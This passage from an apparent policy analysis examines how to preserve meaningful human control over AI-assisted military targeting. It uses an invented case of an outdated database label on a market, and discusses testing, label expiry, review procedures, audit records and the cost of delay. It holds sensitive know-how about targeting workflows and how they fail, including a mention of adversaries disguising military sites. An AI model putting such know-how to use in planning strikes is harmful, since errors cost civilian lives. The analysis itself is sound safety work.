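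| US defence act for 2026: model assessments | The Pentagon | Only for systems with 500 or more users | Only for systems with 500 or more users | Only for systems with 500 or more users |
| House proposal for 2027 | Nobody yet; the Pentagon if enacted | Probably, if intended to influence force | Yes | Yes |
| UN weapons mandate, November 2026 | Nobody yet | No, unless part of an autonomous weapon | No | Yes, as the subject of the talks |
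| General Assembly exchanges | Nobody | Open for discussion | Open for discussion | Mainly left to the weapons talks |
| Voluntary declarations | Nobody legally | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| British AI policy | The ministry and its forces | Yes | Yes | Yes, with opposition to weapons lacking human involvement |
| NATO principles | Allies, politically | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
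| Anthropic's terms | Customers who accept them | Apparently not | Disputed | Forbidden |

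## Measures that strengthen human control

Few of these rules specify what a targeting staff should do differently day to day. A NATO research group worked on that question for four years, and its study, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (NATO STO), came out on 14 January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the study presents 17 possible methods, including design practices, measures of situational awareness and training. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group sees no universal solution.

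*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British government researchers Boardman and McNeish, builds on the group's work. It describes six aspects of control, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose, power to change what the system does, time to use that power, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Understanding the system includes knowing where its information came from and how good it is, so an officer who cannot see how old a label is has less control, even if the software works perfectly. There is no agreed way to score these aspects. NATO STO called for robust metrics after a symposium on the subject. Until they exist, the case for most measures to strengthen control has to rest on accidents, laboratory results and reasoning.

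An invented case helps to compare the measures. Eight years ago an analyst correctly labelled a walled yard on the edge of a city as an army vehicle workshop. The army left three years later, and traders turned the yard into a wholesale food market. A satellite picture from last spring shows stalls, awnings and delivery vans, but it is in an archive that is not linked to the target database. War then breaks out, and planners search the database for enemy vehicle repair sites.

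### Before anyone uses the system

Classifiers often do worse in the field than in the laboratory, so testers should use the weather, sensor angles and mix of contacts that crews will meet. They should also report the rates of false hostiles and false friends separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show either rate. Such testing can require thousands of contacts. In the earlier radar example, nine in ten hostile labels would be right only if the classifier mislabelled no more than about one harmless contact in 940. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 2,800 harmless contacts with no false hostiles. (With no errors in n trials, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.) They would need another 2,800 after engineers retrained the model.

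The AutoPractices Project's toolkit *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends independent audits, retesting after every update, and deciding in advance how long a system may run before someone reviews it. Researchers compiled the toolkit with 49 technical, military, legal and political specialists. The recommendations are these specialists' judgements, and the toolkit reports no trials of them.

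Testing a classifier would not protect the market, because a person labelled it and the label was correct at the time. Testing the database would help more. If staff rechecked 300 of the 6,000 old entries at random, they would have only a 5% chance of picking the market. But they might find that 45 of the 300 were wrong, and a commander who knew that about 15% of the old entries were false could hardly order strikes based on the rest without checking them.

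Limits on use address conditions that testing did not cover. The toolkit suggests limits on place, time and type of target. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives the example of the Harpy, a munition that circles for up to two hours looking for a particular kind of radar and attacks it without human approval. Because of the time limit, whoever launches it has to predict the situation only two hours ahead. Planners who rely on the yard's label are in effect trusting a prediction that spans eight years.

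Under the one-year rule, no site goes on a target list unless someone has confirmed its use within the past year. The rule would have protected the major's clinic and would also keep the market off the list, but it would leave off some real workshops too. If the rule fails, it will most likely be through exceptions, because the pressure to waive it will be greatest on the first day of a war, when planners want the most targets.

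### What should stay attached to a label

To preserve the evidence behind a label, the label should include its source, its date and any doubt the analyst had, which takes a few seconds per entry. Recording doubt would not have helped the market, because the analyst justifiably had none. The date would help if it showed when somebody last observed the site. Many programs instead show when somebody last edited the record, so correcting a misspelt street name last month would make an eight-year-old observation look new.

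In experiments, people relied on an aid more sensibly when the display showed its reliability. But before Minab, senior officers reportedly saw warnings about old records and approved the targets anyway. An expiry date is stronger than a warning because the label changes when the date passes, and someone has to act to change it back.

How often a site's label needs rechecking depends on how quickly sites of that type change use. Suppose that 2% of workshops and depots change use every year. The share of labels still right after t years is 0.98 to the power of t, which is 96% after two years and 85% after eight. A force that will tolerate 5% wrong labels has to recheck each site about every two and a half years. For 6,000 sites that means 2,400 checks a year, or six full-time analysts if a check takes five hours. Some checks would take much longer, for example if a roof hides everything and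 someone has to find a source on the ground. Airfields need checking less often than warehouses, because few of them turn into something else.

Expiry would have caught the outdated label on the market, but two years late. The army was still there at the first recheck, after two and a half years, so an analyst would have renewed the label. The army left six months later, and the label would have stayed in force until the second recheck. An analyst with many renewals due might also renew labels without checking them, so the database should reject any renewal that does not cite a new observation.

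An expired label should become "unknown". Software must not then restore the old category, and nobody should treat "unknown" as a weaker kind of "hostile". The Vincennes crew had a standing instruction to assume that unknowns were enemies. This is easy to avoid in planned strikes, because an unknown site can stay off the list until someone looks at it. An air-defence crew cannot ignore an unknown aircraft, so commanders have to give the crew options other than firing, such as calling on civil frequencies or asking another ship. The drawback is a map with many more unknowns, which planners will dislike and may try to reduce.

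### When a label moves to a new use

A label that is good enough for a map may not be good enough for a target list. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) discuss almost exactly this case in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, where software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead people further down the chain to use force. They propose that humans make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values directly or later on, and that machines only carry them out. They also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. Taken literally, this would forbid all automatic hostile labels, including those that warn a ship of a missile. A more workable version would let software display the label but not pass it to a target list or a weapon until a person has made a new check.

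Armies already have a procedure that would suit this check. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the US Army's research laboratory, describe the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and their own tasks so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. A planner who receives a label from someone else could similarly state what the site is, how this is known, and when someone last looked at it. For the yard he would have to say, "It is a vehicle workshop, according to one entry, and nobody has looked for eight years." Saying this aloud would make it harder to proceed without checking. If each briefing took two people ten minutes, briefings on 1,000 targets would take about 330 person-hours.

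The evidence for such briefings comes from past incidents. Madison and colleagues cite the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, where units relied on radio without meeting face to face and an American aircraft attacked Marines by mistake. They also cite the American bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which killed 42 people and which they attribute to inadequate intelligence and poor communication. These cases show how much harm bad communication can do, but not how many errors a briefing catches. The usual briefing checks whether a subordinate has understood an order, so a planner could pass it by repeating a false description perfectly. To catch that error, the briefing also has to ask how anyone knows the description is true.

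Systems, as well as people, need a check at this point. Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing software when an armed force connects it to other systems. In the invented case, the force as a whole had the information it needed. An image analyst may well have seen the market in the spring, but the planner never spoke to her. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that each member of a team controlling a drone sees only part of the situation, provided that the members together know all of it and share what they know. Linking the imagery archive to the target database would partly achieve this. The link would still fail if nobody had labelled the image "market", because a search would then find nothing to contradict "workshop".

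### What helps a reviewer catch the error

A reviewer can avoid starting from the label by examining the evidence and recording what she thinks the site is before she sees the label from the machine or database. She would write "market" if she looked at last spring's picture, but "vehicle workshop" if the file held only the original one. Her answer would then match the label and make everyone more confident in the mistake.

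Having the reviewer answer first is not enough, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study did so and still usually gave way when the robot disagreed. A disagreement should therefore go to a third person, and the reviewer should not be able to settle it by changing her answer. This adds a few minutes per file, so a crew with 40 seconds to decide cannot do it. It suits photographs best and would suit intercepted phone calls less well, since the words may mean little without the analyst's explanation.

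Recorded answers also let an army test its reviewers. Staff can slip files they know are mislabeled into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches. They would need a very dependable way to stop those files from reaching a weapon.

The best protection for the market is a second source that does not share data with the first, such as the archived picture from spring. Retrieving that picture takes minutes, but getting a new one may take a day or more if it is cloudy. A second satellite also cannot show what is under a roof any better than the first can.

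A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that Western forces cannot keep their present methods of review and operate at machine speed, so they should redesign review and use AI for part of it. It proposes a "live red team", a program that repeatedly challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Such a program could examine every file, which no human staff could do. But if it read only the file on the yard, it would find nothing wrong, because the file described a lawful military target. To catch the error, it would have to search outside the file, and reviewers might then treat a lack of objections as clearance, as some of Maven's users reportedly did. The article accepts that people may defer to such systems too readily and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

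These checks take time. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a person with too little time to the driver of an autonomous car that suddenly hands back control in difficult traffic, who then takes the blame for a badly designed system. A minimum review time amounts to a cap on targets per reviewer. At 20 minutes per file, one person can review at most 36 files in a 12-hour shift, so reviewing 1,000 targets in one shift would take 28 people. A cap mainly requires money and trained staff, and commanders can evade it by counting a clerk as a reviewer.

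Twenty minutes of review would probably be enough to save the market if the reviewer had access to the archive. With only the old file, she would probably still give approval, and if she had already made up her mind, she could wait for the timer to run out.

The authority to refuse a target matters once a reviewer has a doubt. Superiors can undermine it without forbidding refusals, for instance by ranking staff on how many targets they approve or by sending a refused target to another reviewer. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of approving a wrong target, planners who can try three reviewers in turn will get it approved 87.5% of the time. A refusal should therefore stay in the file, and only a named senior officer who gives written reasons should be able to override it. Some real targets will escape because a reviewer was too cautious. In the market case, the authority to refuse would not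 help until the reviewer had seen the picture or the date.

### After the strike

If every check fails and a missile hits a market, records of how the system was used may still protect people elsewhere. The AutoPractices Project recommends collecting data during use, like the "black box" on an airliner. The record would have to include what was on each person's screen at the time, because someone may correct the database afterwards. It should also show which version of the software was running, what the reviewer wrote before seeing the label, and who overrode whom. Investigators could then search for every other site whose label depended on the same source or had gone as long without a check, and change those labels to "unknown" the same day.

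The American inquiry into the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021 shows why keeping records is worthwhile. As War on the Rocks points out, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and what they assumed. If software proposes a target and nobody can trace how it did so, investigators will learn less from the next inquiry. But records take up storage, an enemy may steal them, and staff who fear prosecution may write less down. An army can also keep excellent records without publishing any of them.

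An error can be investigated only after someone notices it. Boardman and McNeish call for ways to report mistakes and losses of control, and for an organisational culture that supports such reporting. Reports also have to reach the people who maintain the label. If an image analyst had noted the market last spring in a tool that planners never open, her note would have had no effect, much as happened at Minab.

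The AutoPractices Project recommends that reviewers compare results with the original risk assessment and decide whether to keep, update, pause or discontinue a system. Commanders should set the threshold for suspending a system in advance, because it is easy to find reasons to keep using one during a war. For example, if commanders tolerate 1% wrong targets and thoroughly check 200 strikes, they would expect two errors and could suspend the system at six. A system that met the standard would reach six errors by chance only about 2% of the time, while one with a 5% error rate would do so about 94% of the time.

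That rule works only if the people checking the strikes start from fresh evidence rather than the original target file. Withdrawing a program in mid-campaign may also send staff back to a method that is slower and no more accurate. The same rule could apply to a category of database entries, which is the only form of withdrawal that would affect the market's label.

### The cost of delay

Officers object that delay also kills people, because while a staff checks its target list, enemy launchers it could have destroyed keep firing at soldiers and cities. An article in War on the Rocks describes a related argument, that a force slower than its adversary accepts a disadvantage and may eventually lose. The article says this is "not necessarily wrong, but it is incomplete", because democracies also depend on allies and public consent, which they can lose through a mistaken strike.

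In any one case it helps to compare the lives at risk on each side. Let q be the probability that the label is wrong, c the chance that a check would reveal it, H the number of civilians a mistaken strike would kill, and D the number of people who would die because a real target survived for the length of the check. Checking first saves lives on average if

q × c × H > (1 − q) × D

For the yard, q might be 15%, c 90% and H 40, so checking would save 5.4 lives on average. If the yard really is a vehicle workshop, leaving it standing for another day might lead to 0.1 deaths. For a truck-mounted launcher that a drone found five minutes ago beside an empty road, q might be 2%, c 50% and H 5, so checking would save 0.05 lives on average. The delay, however, might let the launcher fire and kill one person. Under these invented figures, planners should check the yard but strike the launcher without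 waiting for the check. Real staffs can only guess at D, and the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies whatever the result of the calculation.

The objection largely holds in air defence. Boardman and McNeish accept that the speed of an attack may rule out live human supervision, as in close-in defence, and that control may then have to come from decisions made beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that people who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the situation. A ship's captain must therefore rely mainly on testing, limits on use and well-chosen criteria. Minimum review times are of no use against such fast attacks, but the captain can still keep a person in charge of slower contacts.

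The objection that checks cause delay succeeds much less often against checks on planned strikes, because few targets need delaying. If 50 of 1,000 sites have expired labels, the other 950 strikes can go ahead. Delaying the 50 still helps the enemy, who will empty some of those buildings once the bombing starts, so a real headquarters may escape. An enemy who learns the rule may also try to make military sites look disused or civilian.

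Checking labels before a war avoids most of that delay. Six analysts reviewing expired labels in peacetime would not hold up any attacks, although their salaries would compete with spending that generals find easier to justify. The traders moved into the yard five years before the war began, and an analyst could have checked it at any time in those five years.
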